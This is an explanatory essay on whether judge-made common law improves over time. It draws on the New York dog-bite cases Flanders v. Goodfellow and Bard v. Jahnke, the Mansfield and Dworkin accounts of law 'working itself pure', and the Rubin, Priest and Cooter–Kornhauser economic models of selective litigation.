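# Does the common law converge toward better rules over time?

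## What the claim says and how judge-made law changes

The common law is the law judges make in deciding cases, as distinct from the statutes a legislature passes. It developed in England, and courts in the United States, Canada, Australia, India and other countries once under British rule still rely on it for much of the law of accidents, contracts and property. Nobody drafts it as a whole. A court decides one dispute and writes down its reasons. That decision becomes a precedent, which later courts treat as a reason, often a binding one, to decide similar cases the same way.

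Many lawyers have believed that this process improves the law. William Murray, later Lord Mansfield, told a court in 1744 that the common law "works itself pure", and since 1977 a number of economists have argued that lawsuits eliminate bad rules even when judges are not trying to. The economist Paul Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, credits the modern form of the claim to Richard Posner, a law professor and later a federal judge, who examined common-law doctrines in the 1970s and concluded that they were largely economically efficient. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what exactly it means, and also on how rules change, which is easiest to see in a single case.

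### From a dog bite to a rule

On December 8, 2018, a postal carrier named Rebecca Flanders delivered a package to the house of Stephen and Michelle Goodfellow in New York State. As Stephen Goodfellow took it at the door, a dog of about 70 pounds slipped past him and bit her in the shoulder. She needed several operations. Judge Halligan (2025) set out these facts in *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, a decision of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court.

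An injured person makes a claim by demanding payment on some legal ground, and Flanders had two grounds. Under strict liability, an owner who knew or should have known that an animal was dangerous must pay for the harm it does, no matter how careful the owner was. Under negligence, a person who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the resulting harm.

Most claims end in negotiation. As Rubin explains, the parties settle when the victim expects to gain less from a lawsuit than the other side expects to lose by it, which is usually the case because lawsuits cost money. Suppose both sides think the victim has an even chance of winning $100,000, and each would spend $20,000 on a trial. The victim expects to gain $30,000 and the dog's owner expects to lose $70,000, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off than a trial would. A settlement binds only the people who made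 it and produces no judicial opinion, so the law stays the same. Only litigated disputes can change a rule, and the economists' argument about selective litigation (the idea that people litigate bad rules more often than good ones) starts from that fact.

Flanders and the Goodfellows did not settle. Two other postal workers swore that the dog used to snarl and slam itself against the windows when they delivered mail. The trial court dismissed the case before trial. It rejected the strict liability claim because it saw no evidence that the Goodfellows knew of this behavior, and it held that precedent barred the negligence claim. An intermediate appeals court agreed in 2023. On April 17, 2025, all seven judges of the Court of Appeals reversed.

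They awarded Flanders no money and sent the case back so that a jury could decide what the Goodfellows should have known and the trial court could consider negligence for the first time. Her own dispute was still open when the rule changed for everyone else in New York. This division of work is typical. Trial courts mostly find facts, which matter to the parties, while appeals courts decide points of law, which the courts below them must follow.

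### Following, distinguishing and overruling

The precedent against Flanders was *Bard v. Jahnke*, which the same court had decided in 2006. A carpenter was repairing cow stalls in a dairy barn when a breeding bull, which nobody had warned him about, charged and badly hurt him. New York decisions going back to 1816 conflicted on whether someone injured this way could sue for negligence. The court ruled that he could not, because the owner of a domestic animal was liable for harm it caused only if the owner knew, or was presumed to know, that it was dangerous.

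Stare decisis is the practice of following a precedent even when the court would now decide otherwise. In 2017 a New York appeals court heard the case of a person struck by a metal bicycle rack that a dog had dragged into a busy street. The judges called it "most unsatisfactory" that the victim had no negligence claim, but they ruled that way because an earlier case, *Bard*, bound them. The usual defense of the practice is that people can plan around settled law, like cases come out alike, and courts need not reopen a question each time someone asks.

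A court that dislikes a precedent can distinguish it instead of defying it, which means keeping the precedent but holding that it does not govern the present dispute because some relevant fact differs. In 2013 the Court of Appeals heard a case about a cow that had crossed a neglected fence and caused a car crash. The court let the negligence claim proceed, reasoning that a straying farm animal differed from a bull in its barn. Two years later it declined to extend that exception to dogs. It later allowed negligence claims against veterinary clinics, on the ground that vets know enough about animals to guard against bites. A clinic could then be liable for carelessness with a dog, while an equally careless owner could not. Each exception had a reason, but together they removed *Bard*'s main advantage, its simplicity.

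The remaining option is for the court to overrule the precedent and replace it with a new rule. New York's judges say they do this only "in the rarest of cases". Halligan considered whether *Bard* fitted the general principles of accident law, whether later decisions had undermined it, and how well courts could work with it, and found against it on all three. An injured person in New York can now sue under either strict liability or negligence.

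This may be an example of the common law correcting itself, but the court took nineteen years to fix a problem it had created. A dissenting judge in *Bard* pointed out in 2006 that almost every other state that had considered the question already allowed negligence claims. He also asked why a person should be liable for carelessness with a car but not with a bull. By 2025 the court had more experience of how awkward the rule was, but the central objection had already been raised in 2006.

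### Four claims that go by one name

The claim that the common law converges on better rules can mean any of four things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The most modest claim is that the law settles, meaning that courts arrive at one rule and keep it, whether or not it is any good. A rule that kept reversing or gaining exceptions would count against this. New York's law on animals, for example, wavered for 190 years, settled in 2006, had its first large exception by 2013 and flipped in 2025. Settling isn't guaranteed in theory either. Depoorter and Rubin, in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, describe a model by the economist Douglas Whitman in which each judge wants to impose a preferred rule but loses reputation if the next judge rejects it. The law settles when judges mostly agree, because even those who dislike the precedent follow it, but it swings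 between two rules when opinion is deeply divided.

A bolder claim is that the law settles on the same rule wherever it starts. Evidence against it would be two places with similar conditions whose courts settled on different rules and kept them. By 2015 about 36 American states expressly recognized negligence as a separate ground for liability for animal injuries, including dog bites, and New York has since joined them. This agreement supports the claim less than the number of states suggests, because the states did not reach the rule independently. State judges read one another's opinions, and many had adopted the same passage of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of accident law by the American Law Institute. Rubin also reports a theoretical result that counts against the claim. The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser modeled courts that must respect the results of earlier cases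 and found that, except under implausible conditions, the state of the law depends on the order in which disputes arrive.

Another claim, probably the one most people have in mind, is that the law settles on the best rule available. Agreement between courts does not establish this, because every state could settle on the same bad rule, for instance if the same sort of well-funded party pressed for it everywhere. A settled rule would refute the claim if it stayed in force while courts knew of a better one and were free to adopt it. If negligence is the better rule for dog bites, New York was a small example of this for nineteen years, and a defender of the claim would have to say that nineteen years is too short a time to judge.

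The last version of the claim is only that the law gets better on average. Some changes may make it worse, and it need never settle. One scandal therefore can't refute this version, and one success such as *Flanders* does little to support it. A test would need a fair sample of changes in legal rules, scored by a standard that the scorer fixed beforehand. If about as many changes made the law worse as made it better, the claim would be hard to defend. It would also be hard to defend over the long run if the law behaved as in the models of Robert Cooter, Kornhauser and others that Depoorter and Rubin discuss, where efficient and inefficient rules can continue to coexist. A system like that might improve for a while from a bad start, then stop improving with many bad rules still in place.

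### Better by what standard

"Best" and "better" must be defined independently of which rule survived, or the claim is empty. If survival made a rule better, *Bard* would have been the better rule in 2024 and the worse one in 2026, and no court decision could be evidence that the law had gone wrong.

There are three serious candidates for what makes one legal rule better than another, and Halligan used all of them. She argued from efficiency that *Bard* gave owners little reason to learn about their animals or take precautions. By this standard, the better rule is the one with the lowest total cost to everyone affected, including the cost of precautions. She argued from coherence that *Bard* clashed with the ordinary principles of accident law. And she argued from moral rightness, asking why the victim of a careless owner should bear the cost of the injury.

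In *Flanders* the three standards agreed, which made the judges' task easier, but they don't always agree. Coherence is a weak standard by itself, since New York could have treated careless drivers and careless animal owners alike by letting the drivers off too. A body of law can also be coherent but built on a wicked principle. Economists have built their models on efficiency, and it needs a more exact definition than the other two.

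The classic statement comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbor should have kept someone on board. Under Hand's formula, a person who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Because few precautions remove a risk entirely, economists usually compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

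For example, a household owns a large dog and has no reason to think it dangerous. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that the dog will bite a visitor, and a bite costs the victim $20,000, so the expected harm is $200 a year. An inner gate would cost $60 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 500, reducing the expected harm to $40. The gate is worth having because it prevents $160 of harm for $60. A full-time kennel would prevent the remaining $40 of harm but cost another $300 a year, which is more than it saves. We can now compare what the owner would do under different rules, assuming that courts make no mistakes, lawsuits are free and visitors can do nothing to protect themselves.

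| Rule | Gate? | Owner's yearly cost | Visitors' expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability without knowledge of danger (*Bard*) | No | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Negligence | Yes | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Owner pays for every bite | Yes | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Under *Bard* the owner saves $60 by not buying the gate. Under negligence the owner buys it to avoid an expected $200 in damages, and visitors are not compensated for the few bites that still happen. The owner also buys the gate under a rule that makes owners pay for every bite. Both of these rules are efficient, unlike *Bard*.

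The ranking can change once the cost of lawsuits is included. Arguing about reasonable care takes up lawyers' and courts' time, and if that adds more than $100 a year per household, negligence becomes more expensive than *Bard*. Making the owner pay for every bite avoids those arguments but gives every victim a claim, so whether it remains the cheapest rule depends on what those claims cost to handle. Rubin regards this as the chronic difficulty with Posner's method. Whether a doctrine counts as efficient often depends on costs that nobody has measured, and if Posner's intuition about their size is wrong, so is his conclusion. Unmeasured costs also make it easy to slip into the empty version of the claim, because a scholar who already knows which rule survived can usually think of one that makes that rule look the most efficient.

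### Whether an efficient rule is a good one

The table also shows that negligence and payment for every bite produce the same total, so the two rules are equally efficient. They differ only in whether the owner or the visitor bears the last $40, which matters to the visitor.

In *Is Wealth a Value?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) made a much stronger version of this point. Posner had argued that judges should maximize wealth, meaning the value of everything in a society as measured by what people are willing and able to pay. Dworkin imagined that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. An official simply takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, which raises social wealth by a dollar. Dworkin then supposed that Derek is poor and sick, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it for $2 only because he needs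 medicine, while Amartya is rich and might never read it. Dworkin denied that the situation after the transfer is better in any respect, even one outweighed by the injustice. More wealth may be a means to something good, such as less misery, but then a judge should care about the misery.

Posner (1980) replied in the same volume of the same journal with *The Value of Wealth*. In a passage that Ng (2016) quotes in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization*, he maintained that the principle explains many common-law rules and is also "an ethically attractive guide to social policy, especially in the common law context". Ng, an economist, reads him as accepting the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Posner also appealed to a kind of advance consent: someone who buys a lottery ticket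 and loses has no complaint, and people who gain from cheap and efficient rules over a lifetime are arguably in the same position when one of those rules goes against them.

That argument has some force for dog bites, because many dog owners also visit houses with dogs. It doesn't apply to Derek, who never bought a ticket, and Ng objects that many people who lose from wealth-maximizing decisions are in Derek's position. Another problem is that the amount of wealth depends partly on who already has it, which is awkward for a principle that judges were supposed to use to decide who should get what. Ng imagines a society with 100 units each of two goods. If it all belongs to a person who thinks a unit of the first good is worth two of the second, the total is worth 150 units of the first good. If it all belongs to someone with the opposite taste, the total is worth 300 units of the first good.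 Ng thinks this problem is minor for small decisions that hardly move prices, and a rule about dog bites is surely one of those.

By the mid-1980s Posner had retreated to calling wealth maximization an incomplete guide. He argued that courts can do little about the distribution of wealth, so they may as well attend to efficiency and leave distribution to legislatures. Ng defends a more systematic version of this division of labor, in which judges give a dollar the same weight no matter whose it is and the government redistributes through its general policy on equality. He argues that this leaves every income group better off than if judges had tried to do both jobs. This is probably the best case for judging legal rules by their efficiency, but it depends on the redistribution taking place, which a court that adopts the efficient rule cannot ensure.

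## The argument that judges' reasoning purifies the law

William Murray was Solicitor General, the Crown's second law officer, when he argued *Omychund v. Barker* in 1744. Omychund, a Calcutta merchant, had sued in the Court of Chancery over a debt he said Barker, an English trader, owed him. His Hindu witnesses had testified in Calcutta after taking their own form of oath, which involved touching a Brahmin's foot. The defense objected that English courts heard only witnesses who swore on the Bible.

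The objection had good authority. Sir Edward Coke, a chief justice under James I and the leading legal writer of his century, had written that an infidel could not be a witness. Edward Cavanagh's *Infidels in English Legal Thought* traces to Coke the wider doctrine that non-Christians lacked full access to the common law. But Tani (2023) reports a recent argument that Coke's remarks on infidels in a 1608 case had a different aim, which was to keep conquered peoples in America from becoming English subjects.

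Murray replied that the occasions for a rule do not all arise at once. One kind of Indian had now come before the court, and another might come later. He argued that because a statute can seldom cover every case, the common law, which "works itself pure by rules drawn from the fountain of justice", is superior to an act of Parliament. Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor, sat with the heads of the three common-law courts, and they admitted the evidence. They reasoned that an oath works because the witness expects God to punish a lie, and that a Hindu can expect this just as a Christian can.

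This was one sentence in an advocate's speech, and Murray was trying to win. But he later spent thirty-two years as chief justice, under the title Lord Mansfield, and his opinions fill in the reasoning. English law would be "a strange science indeed", he said in 1774, if judges decided by precedents only. Precedents illustrate principles, and the principles run through all the cases. Put together, the argument has four steps:

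1. Disputes keep turning up facts that no lawmaker foresaw.
2. A judge must decide each dispute on principle and explain how the decision fits with earlier ones.
3. A rule that clashes with principle will sooner or later produce a result that judges can see is wrong.
4. Later judges then drop the rule or narrow it.

After enough cases, the surviving rules should fit principle better than the original ones did. "Better" here means more coherent and more just, without regard to cost. The conclusion depends on two assumptions that Murray's metaphor implies but doesn't state. The first is that the principles are good, which is implied by the phrase "the fountain of justice". The second is that judges remove mistakes faster than they make new ones.

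### Who does the improving

Coke gave an older version of this argument in 1628. He wrote that even a man with all the reason in everyone else's head could not make a law as good as England's, because generations of learned men had "fined and refined" it. They had done so with a trained kind of reason that lawyers acquired through long study and experience. Judges in the next century continued the refining by dropping Coke's own rule about infidel witnesses. *The Concept of the Common Law* (Bray 2025) describes how common-law judges see their own work. It leans toward a similar picture, in which the common law is the custom of legal experts, but takes no position on whether that custom is rational.

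William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) became the standard introduction to the subject, believed that judges found the law rather than improved it. As Oldham (1991) explains in *From Blackstone to Bentham*, Blackstone thought judges must follow precedents unless they were flatly absurd or unjust. A judge who rejected such a precedent declared that it had never been law. This view lets judges correct bad decisions without admitting that they are making law. It also makes it almost impossible to claim that the law has improved, because the rejected decisions were never part of it.

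Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on the same New York court that later decided *Bard* and *Flanders*, gave up this fiction. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921), he admitted that judges make law where no existing rule settles the case, and that they bring their temperaments with them, such as timidity about change or impatience with the present. But he thought that their eccentricities balance, and that the "attrition of diverse minds" produces something with a higher average value than its parts. Economists have since modeled this idea. Cardozo was also confident that what is erroneous in a judge's work "is pretty sure to perish". In a 1928 passage quoted in Shientag's *Lord Mansfield Revisited* (1941), he added that the judicial process can bring the law back into balance without legislation when manners or business change.

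Cardozo did not rely entirely on errors to perish by themselves. His article *A Ministry of Justice*, also published in 1921, complained that legislature and courts moved on "in proud and silent isolation" and called for a permanent body to tell the legislature which rules needed repair.

The economist Friedrich Hayek's account relies least on intention. In *Rules and Order* (1973), he described a judge as trying only to protect the expectations that people had reasonably formed from existing practice. In his account, rules that help people's plans fit together survive, and they produce an order that nobody designed. But if the common law is mainly a custom of legal experts, as Bray suggests, lawyers' expectations may shape it, and it is less clear why rules that suit lawyers should suit everyone else.

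In Coke's and Cardozo's accounts, judges aim at sound decisions and produce a sound body of law as a by-product, while in Hayek's they need not be trying to improve the law at all. The most admired episode of judge-made improvement fits none of these accounts very well. Shientag, himself a New York judge, credits Mansfield with virtually creating the English law of insurance. Mansfield did so deliberately, drawing on Roman and Scottish law and accepting merchants' customs only where they were consistent with honest dealing. His court recorded no more than twenty dissents in his thirty-two years, so there was little of the attrition of diverse minds. The improvement seems to have come more from an able reformer with a free hand, in a field where, as Shientag notes, many of the problems were new and few precedents stood in the way.

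### Dworkin's purer law

Ronald Dworkin took up Murray's phrase in the last chapter of *Law's Empire* (1986), a book about how judges should decide cases that existing rules don't clearly settle. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) quotes a summary of the book's best-known comparison, between a judge and a writer who must add a chapter to a novel that others began. The writer can't ignore the earlier chapters but can decide what kind of story they make. Similarly, a judge looks for principles that fit past decisions well enough and also justify them morally. Dworkin called this approach "law as integrity".

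He wrote that only "sentimental lawyers" cherish the old saying that law works itself pure. They picture a nobler system hidden in the present one and emerging haltingly, so that the law is "better in each generation than the last". He nevertheless saw some truth in the saying, which he explained by distinguishing two kinds of integrity. Under inclusive integrity, a judge respects every constraint that comes with the job, including precedent, the supremacy of the legislature and the authority of higher courts. Under pure integrity, a judge would set those constraints aside and ask what the law would be if it consistently followed the principles of justice that best justify it.

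The New York judges who reluctantly followed *Bard* in 2017, for example, did what inclusive integrity required, but pure integrity would have required them to treat carelessness with a dog like any other carelessness. For Dworkin, their reluctance has a legal basis, because the better rule is already implicit in the principles of accident law and a court with the power to adopt it has a reason to do so.

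This describes an aspiration. Dworkin tells judges what to aim for, but his account allows the law to get worse as well as better, and he gives no reason to expect that the gains will exceed the losses. He even assigned the task of working out the purer law to philosophers instead of judges. *Law's Empire* therefore does not establish that the law actually improves.

### Testing the steps

It is hard to deny that disputes turn up unforeseen facts, though Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and law reformer, came close. He believed a legislature could enact a code so complete that judges would no longer need any discretion. Oldham describes an unpublished plan of Bentham's to give each class of people its own part of the code, with the law of commercial contracts hung in the stock exchange and the law of travel at every turnpike house. Even Bentham accepted that new cases would lead the legislator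 to amend the code, which is most of what Murray's argument requires.

Judges don't necessarily handle unforeseen cases better than legislatures do. A legislature can amend a statute when a surprising case appears. A judge sees one dispute at a time, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that a vivid dispute can mislead a court about what the usual one looks like. The best reply is that a mistake made on unusual facts will also look odd in the next case, which holds as long as someone pays to bring that case.

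Judges who are required to decide on principle may disagree about which principles are right. Lord Camden, Mansfield's rival, warned that if judges measured new cases by moral fitness, each would have "a distinct tribunal in his own breast". Mansfield conceded in 1786 that honest and good men left to their discretion "must and will vary in their sentiments". *Reflections on Dworkin and the Two Faces of Law* (Fallon, 1993) points out that judges who follow Dworkin's method will still differ both about morality and about how much a principle has to fit past decisions.

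Cardozo answered that such differences among judges cancel out, but they can only do so if judges don't all lean the same way. In 1783 the English bar, from which judges were chosen, had fewer than 350 members, all of them men. On many questions that mattered to women, servants or debtors, judges' views probably didn't vary enough to cancel out.

Shared assumptions also make consistency dangerous. The judges in *Omychund* corrected a rule against non-Christians by appealing to the principle behind oaths, that fear of divine punishment keeps witnesses honest. That principle justified admitting Hindus, but it also required courts to exclude anyone who expected no punishment from God, however truthful. A writer in The Spectator complained in January 1857 that English courts would hear a Hindu or a Muslim but not an English unbeliever, so rogues could rob unbelievers with impunity. The judges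 had made the law more coherent and more just to Hindus, but they had also strengthened the basis for excluding unbelievers. Parliament began to let unbelievers testify without an oath in 1869, 125 years after Murray's speech.

This can happen more generally. Suppose courts have decided ten cases, seven on a bad principle and three on a good one. A judge who asks only which principle best fits past decisions will follow the seven and treat the three as mistakes. If the next five judges all reason this way, the count will be twelve to three, and the good principle will look even more like a mistake.

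Dworkin's defenders can reply that his judge does not simply count earlier decisions. *Virtues and Verdicts*, in The New Republic, says the judge must choose the principle that shows those decisions in their most attractive light, which can move the law in dramatic and novel directions. But then the judge's moral judgment removes the error, and consistency contributes little. Another objection, made by Levenbook in *The Sustained Dworkin* (1986), is that Dworkin never gave an adequate reason for starting from the practices that lawyers happen to agree on. He let a judge reject past decisions as mistakes if they conflicted with the best justification of the rest, or if they were unjust by that justification's own principles, but if the agreed practices share an error, these tests may well miss it.

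A better defense of consistency is that applying a bad principle more widely makes its faults easier to see. Each new application may produce an absurd result, and after enough of them somebody will question the principle. In the case of the oath, people eventually did, but they had to persuade Parliament.

A judge may see that a rule is bad and still be unable to get rid of it, as Mansfield found in *Perrin v. Blake*. A man had written in his will that none of his children should sell his land for longer than their own lives. He left it to his son John for life and ultimately to John's heirs. A rule from 1581, with feudal origins, treated those words as giving John an interest he could sell, and he sold it, leaving the heirs with nothing. Mansfield held in 1770 that the man's plain meaning should prevail over the technical sense of his words. A higher court reversed him. Blackstone, who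 took a leading part in the reversal, said that land law was a "fine artificial system" and that anyone who broke one link endangered the whole chain. The rule lasted in England until a statute abolished it in 1925.

Oldham regards defeats like this as comparatively rare. Mansfield could usually avoid a bad precedent by distinguishing it or by doubting that the reporter had recorded the case correctly. Modern courts can still distinguish a precedent, but they have much less room to question how it was reported, because that method depended on the poor quality of eighteenth-century law reports.

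Judges can also discard good rules. In 1785 Mansfield ruled that a married woman who lived apart from her husband on her own allowance could be liable on her contracts, so people could safely do business with her. His successor, Lord Kenyon, overruled the decision in 1800. Kenyon had no patience with "late loose notions" and thought he was purifying the law by restoring the established rule. Legislation later went much further than Mansfield had. A defender of Murray can fairly say that the better view won in the end, but judges had already adopted it and then rejected it.

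### Bentham's objection to the method

Bentham's deeper complaint was that judges make law after the fact, which would be a problem even if they usually chose well. He wrote that they make law the way a man makes laws for his dog, by waiting until the dog does something he dislikes and then beating it. A court that improves a rule applies the new version to people who acted under the old one. Bentham warned any reforming judge that "partial amendment is bought at the expense of universal certainty". Mansfield's contemporaries had reason to take this warning seriously, because a buyer who had relied on the old rule in *Perrin* stood to lose the land if Mansfield's ruling survived.

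Posner answered Bentham in 1976 by comparing judges with legislatures. He wrote that Bentham "worried about all monopolies except the most dangerous, the monopoly of political power". A legislature strong enough to enact a perfect code could also enact a terrible one, while judges who work in small steps do less damage at a time. This is a good argument against giving a legislature all the power Bentham wanted it to have, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint of someone who loses a lawsuit under a rule that did not exist when he acted.

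Mansfield's own answer was to limit what judges should correct. In 1760 he said that where a rule of property rests on an established error, judges should follow it until the legislature changes it, because a new ruling would unsettle old transactions. Judges could freely correct errors in court practice, because doing so caused no such harm. This meets much of Bentham's complaint, but it leaves in place the mistakes people have relied on most. Hayek admired judge-made law but ended up close to the same position. He called the development of case law "a sort of one-way street", because judges who have gone a long way in one direction often cannot turn back without defeating the expectations they are there to protect. He thought legislation might then be the only practicable way out.

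## The argument that lawsuits weed out inefficient rules

Coke, Cardozo and Hayek all credited judges with improving the law, although Hayek thought they did so without trying to. In 1977 Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest published articles in the same issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies* arguing that litigants could improve it instead. In their models, judges don't prefer efficient rules and may not know which rules are efficient, but people litigate inefficient rules more often, which gives courts more chances to replace them. If so, the law could improve even if judges decided cases at random.

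### Two parties with many cases ahead of them

Rubin's argument is about repeat players, parties who expect many similar cases and so care about the precedent as well as the verdict. Suppose sparks from a railroad's engines set fire to crops beside the track, and one company insures all the farms along the line. The railroad could prevent the fires with spark guards costing $100,000 over the coming years. If the railroad doesn't have to pay for burned crops, it has no reason to buy the guards, and the fires cost the insurer $150,000 over the same period. The efficient rule is to make the railroad liable, because it would then spend $100,000 to prevent $150,000 of damage.

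Suppose that challenging a rule in court costs $60,000 and that the court is equally likely to choose either rule. Under the inefficient rule, the insurer has an even chance of saving $150,000, which is worth $75,000, so it expects to gain $15,000 by suing. Under the efficient rule, the railroad has an even chance of saving $100,000, which is worth $50,000, so it would expect to lose $10,000 by suing. The insurer therefore keeps suing until a court makes the railroad liable, and the railroad then doesn't challenge the new rule. The inefficient rule has a one in eight chance of surviving three lawsuits, even though the judges have no preference for the efficient one.

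The result depends on what a lawsuit costs. At $40,000, the railroad would also find it worthwhile to sue, and the law would switch back and forth. At $80,000, nobody would sue, and the inefficient rule would stay.

The example also leaves out settlement. The railroad would lose $50,000 on average if the insurer sued, plus its own legal costs, so it might pay the insurer to drop the case. In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1978), Posner and the economist William Landes write out Rubin's condition, under which the parties go to trial only if a trial is worth its cost to the two of them combined. Making the railroad liable would save the two companies $50,000 between them, and an even chance of that is worth $25,000. If each side's legal costs are $10,000, the insurer wants at least $65,000 to drop the case and the railroad will pay at most $60,000, so they go to trial. If their combined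 costs exceed $25,000, they settle. If the efficient rule were already in place, changing it would cost them $50,000 between them, so they would never litigate it, however low their legal costs.

Settlement therefore makes the efficient rule less likely to be overturned, but it also protects rules that are only slightly inefficient. If the spark guards cost $140,000, an even chance of switching to the efficient rule would be worth only $5,000 to the two companies together, which would hardly pay for a trial.

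The insurer could also avoid the courts by paying the railroad to fit the guards. Rubin's argument is meant for losses that people can't bargain away like this, such as when ships collide or cars hit strangers. Landes and Posner point out that where people can bargain, a bad rule can do no more harm than the trouble of contracting around it. In their example, a company loses the film it is developing for a photographer who took a trip to Africa. If the law made the company pay for the whole trip, the company could print a clause limiting its liability to the price of the film, and photographers with valuable pictures could pay extra for more care.

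*Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin 1982) restates that Rubin's result depends mainly on each party representing the interests of everyone who will be on the same side of such disputes in future. If neither party expects another case, neither has a reason to fight over the precedent, and the law stays as it is. If only one party expects more cases, the precedents come to favor that party, whether or not this is efficient.

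### Higher stakes and indifferent judges

Most accident victims don't expect to be hurt in the same way again, so Rubin's argument doesn't cover them. Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, notes that if neither party expects to face a similar dispute again and both agree about their chances at trial, they always settle. Priest avoided this result by allowing the parties to disagree about their chances.

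Suppose a victim sees a 70 percent chance of winning, the defendant puts the victim's chance at 50 percent, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. If $100,000 is at stake, the victim values the claim at $70,000 and the defendant values it at $50,000. This $20,000 gap is smaller than the $40,000 they would save between them by avoiding a trial, so they can still find a settlement that both prefer. If $300,000 is at stake, the gap grows to $60,000 and they go to trial. So for a given disagreement about the odds, larger disputes are more likely to reach a judge.

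Priest added that inefficient rules lead to larger losses. They put the burden on the party worse placed to prevent harm, so accidents are more frequent and do more damage. More disputes over inefficient rules therefore reach court, and a larger share of those rules comes up for replacement. Priest's argument doesn't require judges to favor efficiency, only to pick the efficient rule in some constant proportion of cases, whichever rule is in force.

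The argument's weak point is its claim that inefficient rules reach court more often. An inefficient rule may cause more accidents but also give victims less reason to sue. In Miceli's model, the defendant doesn't know the size of each victim's loss and offers every victim the same settlement. A victim refuses it and goes to trial only if the loss is greater than the two sides' combined trial costs divided by the victim's chance of winning.

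For instance, suppose that under a no-liability rule dog owners pay for a bite only if a court departs from precedent, and under strict liability they always pay unless it does. Suppose also that victims win 20 percent of trials under no liability and 80 percent under strict liability, that a trial costs $16,000 in all, and that losses are spread evenly from zero to $100,000. Under no liability, only the one victim in five who lost more than $80,000 goes to trial. Under strict liability the threshold is $20,000, so four in five go to trial. In the earlier example of the gate, every thousand households had 10 bites a year without it and 2 with it. No liability would then produce 2 trials a year and strict liability 1.6, so five times as many accidents would lead to only slightly more lawsuits. If victims' chance of winning under no liability fell to 16 percent, none of them would go to trial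 and no judge would ever consider the rule.

Miceli partly defends this argument by noting that lawsuits are themselves costly, so a rule that produces many of them is less efficient for that reason, and selection rightly works against it. This defense applies to bad rules that cause many lawsuits, but not to a bad rule that keeps victims out of court because they expect to lose.

In a 1978 article, the economist John Goodman argued that the side that would benefit from the efficient rule usually has more to gain, so it spends more in court and is more likely to win. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend on lawyers. The insurer stands to save $150,000 and the railroad $100,000. If the insurer spends $36,000 and the railroad $24,000, neither can do better by spending more or less, and the insurer wins 60 percent of the time. The side favoring the efficient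 rule therefore usually presents the better argued case, even though the judge doesn't care about efficiency.

According to Rubin, Gordon Tullock objected to Goodman's mechanism on the grounds that groups spend money on lobbying just as they do on lawsuits, so if spending makes judge-made law efficient, it should do the same for statutes. Rubin largely accepted the comparison. He argued that many efficient parts of American property law come from nineteenth-century statutes, such as the New York laws of 1827–28 that simplified the old feudal forms of land ownership. If he is right, the advantage of leaving the law to judges is smaller than Posner believed.

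### How many good rules survive

Rubin and Priest described the direction in which legal rules change. Cooter and Kornhauser (1980) asked where that change would end in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges*. They used a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Miceli (2010) gives a simplified version with only two kinds of rule in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*.

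Suppose every rule is either efficient or inefficient. In each period, people litigate an inefficient rule with probability p and an efficient rule with probability r. Whenever a rule comes to court, the judge chooses the efficient version with probability q. In each period, an inefficient rule therefore becomes efficient with probability pq, and an efficient rule becomes inefficient with probability r(1 − q).

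Let s be the share of rules that are efficient. The share gained in each period is (1 − s)pq and the share lost is s × r(1 − q). The total stops changing when these are equal, which happens when

s = pq / (pq + r(1 − q)).

If people litigate 30 percent of inefficient rules and 10 percent of efficient ones in each period, and judges are equally likely to choose either kind of rule, the long-run share of efficient rules is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75 percent. The table includes this and other results.

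| Inefficient rules litigated per period (p) | Efficient rules litigated per period (r) | Chance that the judge picks the efficient rule (q) | Long-run share of efficient rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 82% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The last row is Rubin's railroad example, in which nobody finds it worthwhile to challenge the efficient rule. If people challenge efficient rules even occasionally, and judges sometimes overturn them, some inefficient rules always remain. With impartial judges, people would have to litigate inefficient rules 99 times as often as efficient ones for 99 percent of rules to be efficient.

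Rules keep changing even when 75 percent of them are efficient. Of 2,000 rules, 1,500 would be efficient and 500 inefficient. In each period people would litigate 150 of each kind, and judges would replace 75 of each, so as many changes would make the law worse as would make it better. Selection would still favor efficient rules, which would last 20 periods on average, while inefficient ones would last fewer than 7. But the law would have stopped improving.

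The law could also get worse. If 90 percent of the rules were efficient to begin with, 87 percent would be efficient after one period, and the share would keep falling toward 75 percent. In the model, therefore, the law improves on average only if the share of efficient rules starts below its long-run level.

In the second row of the table, judges pick the efficient rule only a quarter of the time, which exactly cancels the effect of selection. Depoorter and Rubin report a general version of this result from a 2009 article by Miceli. Bias outweighs selection if the fraction of judges biased against the efficient rule is larger than the fraction of litigated cases that involve an inefficient rule. With three inefficient rules in court for every efficient one, more than three-quarters of judges would have to be biased. Selection can thus outweigh considerable bias against efficient rules, if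 inefficient rules really are litigated that much more often. The formula doesn't explain why judges would lean one way or the other.

Miceli (2010) uses the model to explain why negligence has lasted as the main rule of American accident law. The historian Morton Horwitz had argued that nineteenth-century judges adopted it to subsidize railroads and other growing industries. Miceli suggests that it survived after that motive disappeared because it is efficient and selection protected it. This explanation holds only if people litigate negligence less often than the alternatives, but arguments about whether someone took reasonable care can produce a lot of litigation.

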